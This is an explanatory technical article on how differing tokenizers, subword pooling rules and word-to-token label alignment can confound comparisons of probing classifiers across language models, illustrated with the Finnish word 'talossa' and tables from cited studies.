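# Tokenization and token pooling as confounds when probes are compared across language models

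## How a word-level probe works and what can confound it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to test whether those activations encode some property of the text, such as a noun's grammatical case or a verb's tense. The language model stays frozen during this training. If the classifier predicts the property well for words it did not see in training, researchers conclude that the activations encode it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to work from 2015 on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear classifier probe to examine the individual layers of a neural network.

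A researcher can test which of two language models encodes a property better by running both on the same labelled sentences, training the same kind of classifier on each and comparing the accuracies. The labels usually belong to whole words, but language models compute on tokens, and two models can split the same word into different tokens. Part of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from how each model splits words and how the researcher pools the resulting token representations, rather than from how well each model encodes the property.

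### Tokens, layers and vectors

A token is one unit of a model's input and can be a whole word, part of a word, a byte, or sometimes more than one word. A tokenizer uses a fixed procedure and vocabulary to turn text into tokens before the model processes it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how models reassemble words from their parts, gives the example of "table", which can be a single token or, if the experimenter forces a split, "ta" followed by "ble". A split word is one that a given tokenizer represents with two or more tokens. The same word may be whole for one tokenizer and split for another.

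The model first looks up a starting vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the same wherever the token occurs, apart from information about its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for each token, mixing in information from other tokens in the text. These new vectors are the layer's activations. Llama 2 7B, the main model in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a one-token word has 32 activation vectors and a two-token word has 64. The base version of BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

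Models also differ in which tokens can affect a token's vector. In BERT, the vector can include information from the whole sentence, while in Llama and most current text generators, which work from left to right, it includes nothing from later tokens. When a word is split, the vector of its first piece can therefore include information from the last piece in BERT but not in Llama.

### From text to score

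A word-level probe experiment takes six steps:

1. Tokenize: the model's tokenizer turns each sentence into tokens.
2. Run the model: the researcher feeds the tokens through the frozen model and stores the vectors from one layer, or from each layer in turn.
3. Attach labels to tokens: since the annotation marks words, some procedure has to decide which tokens belong to which labelled word. This is label alignment.
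4. Pool: a rule turns the vectors of a word's tokens into the one vector that the probe reads.
5. Train the classifier on the pooled vectors and labels of the training words.
6. Measure the classifier's accuracy on words held out from training.

Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, followed this scheme with two models that each cover more than a hundred languages, mBERT (the multilingual version of BERT) and XLM-RoBERTa. Each grammatical task covered one language, one part of speech and one feature, such as choosing which of 12 cases a Finnish noun is in. For each task they drew 2,000 sentences for training, 200 for development and 200 for testing, and no word was a target in more than one set. Their classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units and about 40,000 trainable parameters. They kept it small so that it would have to use the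 vectors instead of memorising the data.

Many probes are simpler still. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's dictionary form and its inflection, and one of their two classifiers was a ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X has one row per training word, containing that word's pooled vector. Y marks each word's correct class with a 1 and every other class with a 0, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights W small. Multiplying a new word's vector by W gives one number per class, and the probe predicts the class with the largest number. Because pooling happens before this calculation, the formula contains one vector per word, however many tokens the word was split into.

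The usual notation also leaves out details that matter for a word-level probe. Belinkov writes a probe's performance as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f the model under study, D_O the data that trained the model and D_P the labelled data for the probe. The score depends on all four, not on f alone. However, the notation includes the tokenizer only as part of f and omits the pooling rule entirely. Belinkov also warns that a high score shows that the probe can recover the property from the vectors, but leaves open whether the model uses it.

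### The example of "talossa"

The Finnish word "talossa" means "in the house". "Talo" means "house", and the ending -ssa marks the inessive case, which expresses location inside something. The *Case* page of Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme from which Ács and colleagues took their grammatical labels, lists "talossa" as an example of the inessive. Other case endings give "talosta", which means "out of the house", and "taloon", which means "into the house". A working case probe should label "talossa" as inessive, and the only evidence for that within the word is its last three letters.

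The table shows three ways a tokenizer might represent the word. The splits are invented for illustration.

| Split | First token | Last token | Where the ending is |
|---|---|---|---|
| talossa | talossa | talossa | in the only token, together with the stem |
| talo + ssa | talo | ssa | alone in the last token |
| ta + lossa | ta | lossa | in the last token, together with half of the stem |

Now suppose that a word has m tokens, and that their vectors at the chosen layer are h₁, h₂, …, hₘ. The three common pooling rules produce the word's vector v as follows:

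- First-token pooling: v = h₁
- Last-token pooling: v = hₘ
- Mean pooling: v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) / m

For a word of one token the rules agree, so the choice matters only for split words. (There is also learned pooling, in which the weights of the different tokens are trained together with the probe.)

A first-token probe reads a different token under each split. When "talossa" is whole, the probe reads the vector of a token that contains the ending. Under talo + ssa it reads the vector of "talo", which would also be the first token of "talosta" if the tokenizer cut that word in the same place. Under ta + lossa it reads the vector of "ta", which also begins "talvi" (winter) and "taivas" (sky). A last-token probe is less affected, because the last token contains the ending in all three splits, but that token is "talossa" in the first, "ssa" in the second and "lossa" in the third.

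Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) point out in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* that mean pooling, which averages every token's vector, may cancel out some of the information, while the last token's vector may not contain everything about the word. One of the two models they studied, ByT5, reads text as bytes, so "talossa" is seven tokens long and its last token is "a", the same as in "talosta".

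A token's vector may also contain information from other tokens. In a model like BERT, the vector of "talo" can pick up the ending from the next token, "ssa". In a left-to-right model it cannot, so a first-token probe can use only information from the stem and the words before it. Sometimes that is enough, because Finnish adjectives take the case of their noun. In "isossa talossa" (in the big house), the adjective already shows the case. The probe would then get the case right, but this would be little evidence of how the model represents "talossa".

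### What can differ when the text and the classifier do not

A confound is a factor that differs between the compared models and changes the score, but is not what the researcher wants to measure. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from outside probing. The models in that study succeeded less often on longer target words. Longer words also tend to have more tokens, so this result alone could not show whether word length or token count was the cause. The study separated the two effects statistically and repeated the analysis on five Qwen models that share one tokenizer, so that differences between tokenizers could not interfere. Word length turned out to be the cause.

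When a probe comparison holds the labelled sentences and the classifier fixed, the first step still differs if each model uses its own tokenizer, as in Li and Subramani's experiments. The second step is supposed to differ, since the comparison is about the models' activations, but it also introduces unwanted differences in depth and vector length. The models that Li and Subramani probed have between 12 and 48 layers, so the sixth layer is halfway up the smallest and an eighth of the way up the largest. Leaving aside constant terms, a linear probe for 12 cases has 9,216 weights if the vectors have 768 numbers and 49,152 if they have 4,096, so the classifier keeps the same design but changes size. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a larger probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its high score reflects the probe rather than the model. Ács and colleagues largely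 avoided both problems by choosing two models with 12 layers and vectors of equal length.

Those two confounds would exist even if tokenizers never split words, but the ones introduced in steps three to six depend on splitting. The word "talossa" shows how they can rank one model above another when there is no difference in what the models encode. Suppose two left-to-right models encode Finnish case equally well, but model A's tokenizer splits the word into talo + ssa and model B's keeps it whole. With first-token pooling, A's probe gets a vector computed before the model has processed the case ending, while B's probe gets one that includes it, so B scores higher.

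If the probes instead use last-token pooling and take their vectors from the input embeddings, before the first layer, A's probe receives the vector of "ssa". If A's tokenizer splits other nouns the same way, that exact vector appeared many times in the probe's training data, for instance in "autossa" (in the car), always with the label "inessive". The probe only has to memorise the token's label. B's probe receives the vector of a token that was not in its training data, so it must generalise from other whole words. This time A is likely to score higher, although the models, sentences, labels and classifier are the same as before.

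Holding out words does not prevent this, because the tokens of a held-out word can still occur in the training words. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes for the spelling of words, lists among its limitations that some of the measured accuracy may therefore reflect the identity of a word's last token. Ács and colleagues allow no target word to appear in two sets, but this rule does not stop the sets from sharing tokens.

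Two probe scores alone cannot show how much each cause contributed to the difference between them. Antall and Saha (2026) make this argument in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* about tokenizers in small models trained to find names in text. The tokenizers they wanted to compare differed in how finely they cut words and in where they put the boundaries, and the finer cutting also changed how much the pooling rule mattered. If one model's probe beats another's by five points, all five might come from better encoding. The same gap would appear if pooling contributed eight points and the winning model's encoding were three points worse.

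### Early choices of pooling rule

Early researchers who needed a pooling rule for BERT chose different ones. Devlin, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used the first token of each word for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations, both when they fine-tuned the whole model and when they left it frozen. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged each word's token vectors to look for whole syntax trees in BERT. They mention the averaging in a footnote and comment that their results are therefore a lower bound on what BERT can do. Kitaev, Cao and Klein (2018), in *Multilingual Constituency Parsing with Self-Attention and Pre-Training*, kept only the last token of each word.

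Of these three, only Hewitt and Manning built a probe in the strict sense. The others built a tagger and a parser and treated pooling as an engineering detail. Kitaev and colleagues briefly tried the first token instead and saw no substantial effect on their accuracy in English, where tokenizers leave most words whole. In Finnish, the same choice can change a case probe's accuracy by tens of percentage points.

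Researchers still disagree about which token to use. Antall and Saha describe the first token as the common default, whereas another study used the last token for all 25 of its models because earlier work had located word-level meaning there. That study, by Li and Subramani, lists this choice as a limitation because the last token is a natural choice for models that work from left to right but "may not be optimal for all architectures and models".

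## Why tokenizers split the same word differently

Real tokenizers differ in the same way as the three invented splits of "talossa". Developers normally fix the tokenizer before they train the language model. They run a learning algorithm over a large collection of text, which produces a vocabulary (the list of all tokens the model can receive) and a procedure for dividing new text into those tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) traces the differences between tokenizers to the training text, the learning algorithm and the preprocessing that comes before the algorithm.

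### Normalization and pre-tokenization

Normalization rewrites the raw text in a standard form. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows "é" to be written either as one character or as "e" followed by a combining accent. Qwen 3's tokenizer converts text to the one-character form. The tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o leave the text as it is, so they may split the same word differently in two files that look identical on screen.

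Some tokenizers also convert text to lower case. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found that lowercasing Nepali written in the Latin alphabet cut the number of tokens per word by 12.7 to 14.4%. This reduction was nearly as large as the whole spread among the tokenizers of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral on that text.

Pre-tokenization then cuts the text into chunks, usually at spaces and punctuation. The learning algorithm works only inside these chunks, so most tokenizers cannot learn a single token for "New York", however common it is. A few newer algorithms, such as SuperBPE, can merge across spaces. The rules also vary for contractions. GPT-2's tokenizer always cuts "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", the tokenizer of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, can keep it whole, and mBERT's makes the apostrophe a separate piece. Meister (2026) points out in *TokEval* that pre-tokenization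 determines which stretches of text can become tokens. Two tokenizers with the same algorithm and training text can therefore end up with different vocabularies if their pre-tokenization rules differ.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. Starting from single characters or bytes, the algorithm counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the training text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from its characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

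The table applies two invented merge lists to "talossa".

| Step | Merge in list A | Result | Merge in list B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | t a l o s s a | | t a l o s s a |
| 1 | s + s | t a l o ss a | t + a | ta l o s s a |
| 2 | ss + a | t a l o ssa | l + o | ta lo s s a |
| 3 | t + a | ta l o ssa | lo + s | ta los s a |
| 4 | l + o | ta lo ssa | s + a | ta los sa |
| 5 | ta + lo | talo ssa | los + sa | ta lossa |

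List A could come from text with a lot of Finnish, where the case ending -ssa is frequent enough to become a token early. List B could come from text with more Spanish, where "los" is a common word. Both lists contain the same five letters and have five merged tokens each, so vocabulary size doesn't explain the difference.

Neither list separates stems from endings consistently. For "talosta" (out of the house), list A produces talo + s + ta and list B produces ta + los + ta. List A isolates the ending -ssa but cuts -sta in two.

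### WordPiece and Unigram

BERT's tokenizer uses WordPiece, which also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs. At each step it chooses the merge that most increases the likelihood of the training text. This favours pairs whose parts occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, such as "q" and "u". To split a new word, the tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning, then does the same with the rest.

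The Unigram algorithm works in the opposite direction. It starts with a very large set of candidate tokens and repeatedly removes the ones that contribute least to the likelihood of the training text. Every token x that remains has a probability p(x), and the tokenizer chooses the split of a word with the highest product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₘ)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.002 for "talo", 0.004 for "ssa", 0.01 for "ta" and 0.0001 for "lossa". Then talo + ssa scores 0.000008 and ta + lossa scores 0.000001, so the tokenizer splits "talossa" into talo + ssa. If the probability of "lossa" were ten times higher, ta + lossa would score 0.00001 and the tokenizer would use that split instead. Two Unigram tokenizers can therefore split a word differently even if their vocabularies are identical.

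The algorithm alone can change how a tokenizer splits numbers. Meister trained dozens of tokenizers with about 128,000 entries each. None of the five Unigram tokenizers in her main comparison learned a token with more than one digit, whichever pre-tokenization rules she used, while byte-pair encoding learned three-digit tokens where the rules allowed them. It is not always clear which algorithm a model uses. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the Gemma 2 paper describes a Unigram tokenizer, but a widely used implementation specifies byte-pair encoding.

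### Markers, vocabularies and bytes

List B splits "talosta" into ta + los + ta, with the same token at both ends. Many tokenizers prevent this by marking a token's position in the word. BERT's tokenizer puts "##" in front of every token that continues a word, so "ta" and "##ta" are separate entries with separate starting vectors. XLM-RoBERTa's marks the start of each word with a special symbol. GPT-2's attaches the preceding space to the word, so it may treat a word differently at the start of a text, where no space precedes it, than in mid-sentence.

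A larger vocabulary can hold more whole words, but only in the languages that get the extra entries. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) compared seven tokenizers with vocabularies from 50,257 entries (GPT-2) to 262,145 (Gemma 3), and concluded that how the vocabulary was divided among languages mattered more than its size. On a sample of Chinese text, the tokenizer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used about 42,000 different tokens, while GPT-2's used 6,500. Gemma 3's tokenizer used an average of only 5.3% of its vocabulary per language.

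Tokenizers with vocabularies of almost equal size can also split the same words differently. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) used BERT, which has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, and XLNet, which has 32,000 and uses Unigram. They chose 67,500 pairs of English nouns so that BERT's tokenizer kept both words whole in exactly a third of the pairs (22,500). XLNet's tokenizer kept both words whole in only 12,166.

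A tokenizer's training text affects how it splits words because strings that are frequent in the text get their own tokens. A tokenizer trained on web pages may have a token for the typo "teh". But developers publish little about this text. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) found that papers and model cards rarely disclose how many languages a tokenizer was trained on. Researchers therefore often cannot find out why two tokenizers differ, even though they can measure the difference.

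A tokenizer with byte-level fallback has all 256 possible bytes in its vocabulary and writes a character missing from that vocabulary as a sequence of up to four byte tokens. mBERT has no such fallback and substitutes a single "unknown" token. When a vocabulary covers a script poorly, token sequences can become very long. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that o200k_base, a tokenizer that several OpenAI models share, produces 10.9 tokens per word for N'Ko, which is written in a West African script of the same name, and 1.2 for English.

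### How often tokenizers split words

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. It combines the share of words that a tokenizer splits, r, with the average number of tokens in a split word, k:

fertility = 1 + r × (k − 1)

Two tokenizers can have equal fertility and still split different numbers of words. Ács and colleagues' figures for mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa show this in English.

| Language | Words split, mBERT | Words split, XLM-RoBERTa | Fertility, mBERT | Fertility, XLM-RoBERTa |
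|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.3% | 16.9% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| German | 30.6% | 29.7% | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| Finnish | 67.3% | 53.0% | 2.32 | 1.86 |
| Chinese | 53.5% | 88.5% | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 94.6% | 1.60 | 2.25 |

XLM-RoBERTa's fertility figures for Chinese and Japanese are high partly because its start symbol often becomes a separate token before the first character. This happened in 86.6% of Chinese words and 92.9% of Japanese ones. A one-character word then counts as two tokens, one of which contains no text. Without these symbols, XLM-RoBERTa's fertility would be about 1.3 in both languages, lower than mBERT's.

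Ács and colleagues also compared the splits word by word and found that the two tokenizers treated only 58 of the 2,800 test words in the grammatical tasks identically. Both tokenizers left 51 of those words whole and split the other seven in the same places. The first token was the same for 45.5% of the test words and the last token for 44.7%. The count of 58 is surprisingly low, because the split rates in the table imply that at least 69% of English words are whole in both models. The test words are all nouns, verbs and adjectives, which tokenizers probably split more often than short words like "the", but this may not explain the whole gap. It is therefore safer to treat the count as evidence that the tokenizers often disagree than as an exact rate.

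Newer tokenizers differ too. Altıntaş and colleagues measured how often each of 14 tokenizers splits words in translations of the same sentences, then trained a model with each one. The table gives results for six of the tokenizers, including the one used by XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English | Italian | Turkish | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 110,000 | 10% | 23% | 52% | 31% |
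| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 20% | 55% | 72% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 21% | 55% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 20% | 52% | 71% | 57% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 21% | 32% | 52% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 11% | 41% | 69% | 53% |

Gemma 2's tokenizer splits about half as many English words as Llama 3.2's, so the confound is present even in English-only comparisons. XGLM's vocabulary is nearly the same size as Gemma 2's, but its tokenizer splits far fewer Turkish and Farsi words and more English words.

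The size of the gap between tokenizers depends on which models and texts a study compares. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) measured the fertility (tokens per word) of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, on Wikipedia articles. English took about 1.4 tokens per word with almost every model, while Finnish, Hungarian and five other European languages took between 2.6 and 3.1. Fertility in each language was nearly the same across developers, except that Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 50% more tokens per word than the median model, ranging from 11% more in Bulgarian to 92% more in German. On Ukrainian court documents, though, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) found a large gap between two open model families from 2025, with 2.43 tokens per word for Llama 4 and about 3.90 for Qwen 3.

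Qwen's developers enlarged the vocabulary from 151,665 entries in Qwen 2.5 to 248,044 in Qwen 3.6, according to *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, so two Qwen models may split the same word differently. Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Apertus come from different developers but share one tokenizer. Researchers therefore have to check each model's tokenizer because they cannot infer it from the model's name.

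Fertility figures from different studies are hard to combine. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both use o200k_base, whose English fertility is 1.22 in *The African Language Tax*, 1.24 in *TokSuite* and about 1.4 in *Language Equality has a Price*. The studies used different texts and did not all define a word the same way. Gubler counts characters instead of words in Chinese, which gives Kimi K2's tokenizer a fertility of 0.67. He recommends comparing tokenizers only within one language.

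### Why splitting follows the labels

Tokenizers are much more likely to split rare words than common ones, so splitting can favour some labels in a probe's score, whereas random splitting would only add noise. In the noun pairs of Garí Soler and colleagues, words typically occurred about 5,600 times per billion words of text when BERT's tokenizer kept both nouns in a pair whole, and about 35 times when it split both. The model's training text also contains fewer examples of rare words, so a probe may do worse on split words because they are rare and not because they are split. To separate the two effects, Garí Soler and colleagues made a second dataset from a narrow band of frequencies, but the nouns in its whole pairs were still about four times as frequent as those in its split pairs.

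A word's frequency is related to its grammar. Many of the most common English verbs are irregular, so a tokenizer is likely to have whole tokens for past tenses such as "went" and "said", while the past tense of a rare regular verb is more likely to end in a separate "ed". Inflected forms are also usually longer and less common than the basic form of a word. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "multiply" into two tokens, "multi" and "##ply", and "multiplying" into three, with "##ing" at the end. The number of tokens alone is therefore a clue to the verb form.

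The same relationship appears between languages. *The African Language Tax* found that Zulu and Shona, which attach many prefixes and suffixes to a word, need 2.75 and 2.62 tokens per word with o200k_base, whereas Hausa, which is less inflected, needs 1.64. All three use the Latin alphabet, so script cannot explain the gap, but the study did not isolate the effect of word structure. A probe trained on several languages could therefore use how words are split to infer the language, and then predict any label that is more common in that language.

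Names probably follow the same pattern. A tokenizer trained mostly on English text is likely to have a token for "London" but not for the name of a small Finnish town, so names are probably more common among split words than among whole ones. Garí Soler and colleagues left proper nouns out of their word list, so they did not test this.

### How a token can give the label away

Sometimes a single token is enough to predict the label. Consider a classifier that knows only the last token of each word and no activations at all. The best it can do is to look up the most common label for that token, which gives an accuracy of

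Σₜ P(t) × maxᵧ P(y | t)

P(t) is the share of test words whose last token is t, and P(y | t) is the share of those words labeled y. Suppose 20% of the nouns in a Finnish case task end in the token "ssa", and 95% of these are inessive, the case that means "in". The classifier then gains 19 percentage points of accuracy from these nouns without using a language model. It misses the remaining point because a few words, such as "kissa" (cat), end in the same letters in their basic form.

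If the tokenizer keeps every noun whole, the same method fails, because each held-out word is a new token and the classifier can only guess the most common case. A probe on split words can use the same shortcut as the classifier does when nouns are split. Like model A's probe in the earlier example, it can memorise the vector of "ssa" at the input embeddings. Deeper layers build on that vector and can retain the information.

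BERT's tokenizer isolates suffixes in this way, but not reliably. "Multiplying" and "loafing" both end in the token "##ing", but "hitchhiking" becomes "hitch", "##hi" and "##king", so its last token mixes the suffix with part of the stem. In a probe that sorts verbs into finite forms, infinitives and gerunds, "##ing" almost determines the label. It is weaker evidence for part of speech, since "loafing" can be a noun.

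Whether tokenizer differences are a confound depends on the purpose of the comparison. Ács and colleagues observe that a word's inflection can usually be worked out from its form alone, and they suggest that XLM-RoBERTa did slightly better on inflection partly because its tokens are closer to real stems and endings. A separate suffix token may also help the model itself, which can reuse what it has learned about "dog" and "s" when it processes "dogs". If a researcher wants to know which model's vectors make case easiest to read, the tokenizer is a legitimate part of the answer. But to claim that one model has learned more about case than another, the researcher first has to find out how much of the score the tokens explain, for example with a baseline that uses only token identities.

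The leak can also vary between labels within one task. In the toy example, the inessive has its own token in list A, but "talosta" ends in the token "ta", which is also the last token of "maata", a form of "maa" (land) in a different case. A last-token probe could then score much higher on the inessive than on the case of "talosta", even if the model represents both equally well.

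## Attaching word labels to tokens

A treebank is a collection of sentences in which annotators have labelled every word for its grammar. Label alignment, the step that connects these labels to a tokenizer's tokens, has at least five procedures. They mostly agree on plain English sentences but give different results where token and word boundaries don't match. How often that happens depends on the tokenizer.

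### Tokenizing word by word

The simplest procedure takes the treebank's list of words as its input:

1. Tokenize the next word by itself.
2. Add its tokens to the end of the sentence's token list.
3. Record the word's number once for each of these tokens.
4. Repeat until no words are left.

The output is the list of tokens the model will read and a second list that gives each token one word number, so no token can belong to two words.

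Tokenizing each word separately may give the model tokens that it would not get from running text. GPT-2's tokens normally include the preceding space, so if its tokenizer receives every word without one, the model receives the equivalent of "Thecatispurring". This would put GPT-2 at a disadvantage in a comparison for a reason unrelated to what it encodes. BERT's tokenizer splits text at spaces and discards them, so it produces the same tokens either way. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer adds its start symbol to every word it receives separately, which probably explains why the symbol is so common in the Chinese figures above even though Chinese text has no spaces.

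Even with the missing spaces added, tokenizing word by word can split text in ways the model rarely saw in training. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) distinguishes the canonical split of a string, which is the one the tokenizer produces, from all other token sequences that spell the same string. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "footprint" into "foot" and "print", but its vocabulary allows hundreds of other splits, such as foot + pr + in + t. Models train almost entirely on canonical splits. Word-by-word tokenization can produce a different split when a labelled word is only part of a written word. For example, English treebanks divide "don't" into "do" and "n't", and a tokenizer that receives these pieces separately cannot return GPT-2's usual "don" and "'t".

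### Using character offsets

Many tokenizers can report where in the text each token starts and ends. The researcher can then tokenize the sentence whole, as the model would normally receive it. The input is the sentence and the position of each labelled word in it:

1. Make a list with one entry per character. Write a word's number under each of its characters and −1 under each space.
2. Tokenize the sentence and get each token's span.
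3. Look up the entries inside the span and ignore any −1.
4. Give the token the word number that occurs most often among the remaining entries.

The output is one word number per token, or none if the token is all whitespace.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked through the procedure in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, using GPT-2's tokenizer and the sentence "The cat is purring loudly." Positions start at 0, and spans exclude their end position.

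| Token | Span | Entries in the span | Word | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0–3 | 0, 0, 0 | The | determiner |
| (space)cat | 3–7 | −1, 1, 1, 1 | cat | noun |
| (space)is | 7–10 | −1, 2, 2 | is | auxiliary |
| (space)pur | 10–14 | −1, 3, 3, 3 | purring | verb |
| ring | 14–18 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | purring | verb |
| (space)loudly | 18–25 | −1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | loudly | adverb |
| . | 25–26 | 5 | . | punctuation |

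The word "purring" starts at position 11, but its first token starts at position 10 because it includes the space. The majority rule still assigns that token to the word. A stricter rule that accepted only tokens completely inside a word would lose "cat", "is" and "loudly" and keep only the second half of "purring". The same rule would lose nothing with a tokenizer that leaves spaces out of its tokens.

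Yang, Guo and colleagues used the procedure to find each GPT-2 token's most common part of speech. They gave whitespace tokens their own category, but a part-of-speech probe should leave these tokens out because they are easy to recognise and would raise its accuracy.

Researchers disagree about which word the space belongs to when they measure how probable a word is. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) cites work arguing that the space's probability should count towards the preceding word, because the space marks where that word ends. This does not change the labels, since a space has none, but it matters for the vectors of a left-to-right model, which computes the vector of "(space)pur" before it processes the next token, which shows whether the word continues.

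Offsets don't match a token to a single word when the token contains parts of two. The token then takes the label of the word that contributes more characters to it, which may leave the other word with no token. The researcher also needs a fixed rule for ties, such as choosing the earlier word.

### Tokenizing in segments and checking the result

Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, consider character offsets insufficient because tokenizers attach spaces to neighbouring tokens and can merge the same letters differently depending on context. They trained several models together and had to transfer token probabilities from one tokenizer to another. Their procedure takes the text and one tokenizer:

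1. Tokenize the whole text.
2. Find the words, defined as stretches without whitespace.
3. For each word, tokenize the segment from the end of the previous word to the end of this one.
4. Add the segment's tokens to a second list and record the word's number for each. Whitespace at the very start of the text gets no number.
5. Compare the second list with the full tokenization from step 1.

The output is the full token list with a word number for each token. Since the segments are "The", "(space)cat" and so on, each word keeps the space before it. A related method tokenizes growing prefixes ("The", "The cat", "The cat is") and assigns the tokens that appear at each step to the newest word. It is slower because it retokenizes the beginning of the text at each step, and it goes wrong if a new word changes the tokens before it.

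In the pseudocode that Liu and colleagues published, step 5 compares only the lengths of the two lists. If the lengths differ, the program cuts both lists to the shorter length and continues. Suppose the segments give two tokens for the third word and the full tokenization gives one. Every later token in the full list then gets the word number of the token before it, so the first token of each later word gets the previous word's label. Cutting off the end of the list does not correct this. If the lists have the same length but contain different tokens, the program does not detect the difference. Liu and colleagues write that their implementation has a fallback for tokens that span two words, but a researcher who uses the procedure for a probe should still compare the lists token by token and set aside any sentence where they differ.

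Liu and colleagues tested the transfer from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to Phi-4-mini on texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The error stayed below 0.03% with their procedure, compared with 95 to 105% when they copied values by position, for example from the tenth token of one model to the tenth of the other. A researcher who reused labels aligned for one tokenizer with another would make the same mistake. The low error shows that the transfer preserved each word's total probability, but it doesn't separately test whether each token went to the right word.

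The definition of a word in step 2 fails for Chinese and Japanese, where a stretch without whitespace can be a whole sentence. The error on such text was above 120%. Liu and colleagues reduced it to 1% or less by treating each character as a word, but this does not suit a probe, because treebank labels in these languages often belong to words of several characters.

### Aligning two versions of the text

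Some tokenizers change the text, for example by removing accents, and do not report offsets into the original. The researcher then has two strings, the treebank's sentence and the text that results from joining the tokens, and can align them with an edit script. This is a list of the insertions and deletions that turn one string into the other. The spacy-alignments library, a companion to the text-processing toolkit spaCy, works this way:

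1. Convert both strings to lower case and a common Unicode form, and keep a record of which original character each new one came from.
2. Find the shortest edit script between them.
3. Pair up the characters that the script leaves unchanged.
4. Give each token the word with which it shares the most paired characters.

The output is again a word number for each token. Finnish "Päässä" (in the head) shows why the first step matters. A BERT tokenizer that removes capitals and accents turns it into "paassa". If the researcher compared the two strings directly, only the two "s" characters would match. If the tokens were "paa" and "##ssa", the first would have no matching characters and so would get no word number.

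The procedure fails if the tokenizer makes a change that step 1 does not reproduce. For example, text copied from PDF files sometimes contains "ﬁ" as a single character, which some tokenizers expand to "f" and "i". Unless step 1 does the same, a token "fi" matches nothing in the original. mBERT's "unknown" token never matches, because it contains none of the letters it replaces. The script can also pair the wrong copies of a repeated word. If one string has "had had" and the other has only one "had", the letters don't show which one is missing.

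### Cutting the text at shared boundaries

The procedures so far align one tokenizer with the labels. Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *CSD*, align two tokenizers with each other. Their subject is distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions, here with a different tokenizer. The input is the character spans of both models' tokens for the same text:

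1. Find a position where both models have a token starting, and take one token from each.
2. If one side ends earlier than the other, add that side's next token. Repeat until both end at the same character.
3. Save the two groups of tokens as one chunk.
4. Turn both groups back into text and accept the chunk if they match after Unicode normalization, match apart from whitespace, or consist only of whitespace.
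5. Continue with the next tokens. Mark any stretch without a counterpart as an orphan and leave it out.

The output is a list of chunks, each with its tokens from both models. If the first tokenizer splits "talossa" into talo + ssa and the second into ta + lossa, the two splits share no boundary inside the word, so the whole word is one chunk with two tokens from each model. If the second tokenizer instead produces ta + lo + ssa, there are two chunks: "talo", with one token from the first model and two from the second, and "ssa", with one token from each.

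Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues counted the chunks for four pairs of models.

| Teacher and student | One token on each side | Any other combination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B | 98.17% | 1.83% |
| Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-1B | 97.05% | 2.95% |
| Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-1B-PT | 90.55% | 9.45% |
| Phi-4-mini and Gemma3-1B-PT | 89.75% | 10.25% |

These shares, though they look more reassuring, are hard to compare with the count by Ács and colleagues, in which mBERT's and XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizers split almost all the test words differently. The chunk counts include every punctuation mark and short word, and Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues evaluated mainly on English tasks. Ács and colleagues tested nouns, verbs and adjectives in many languages, so a count like theirs is more relevant to a probe of Finnish case.

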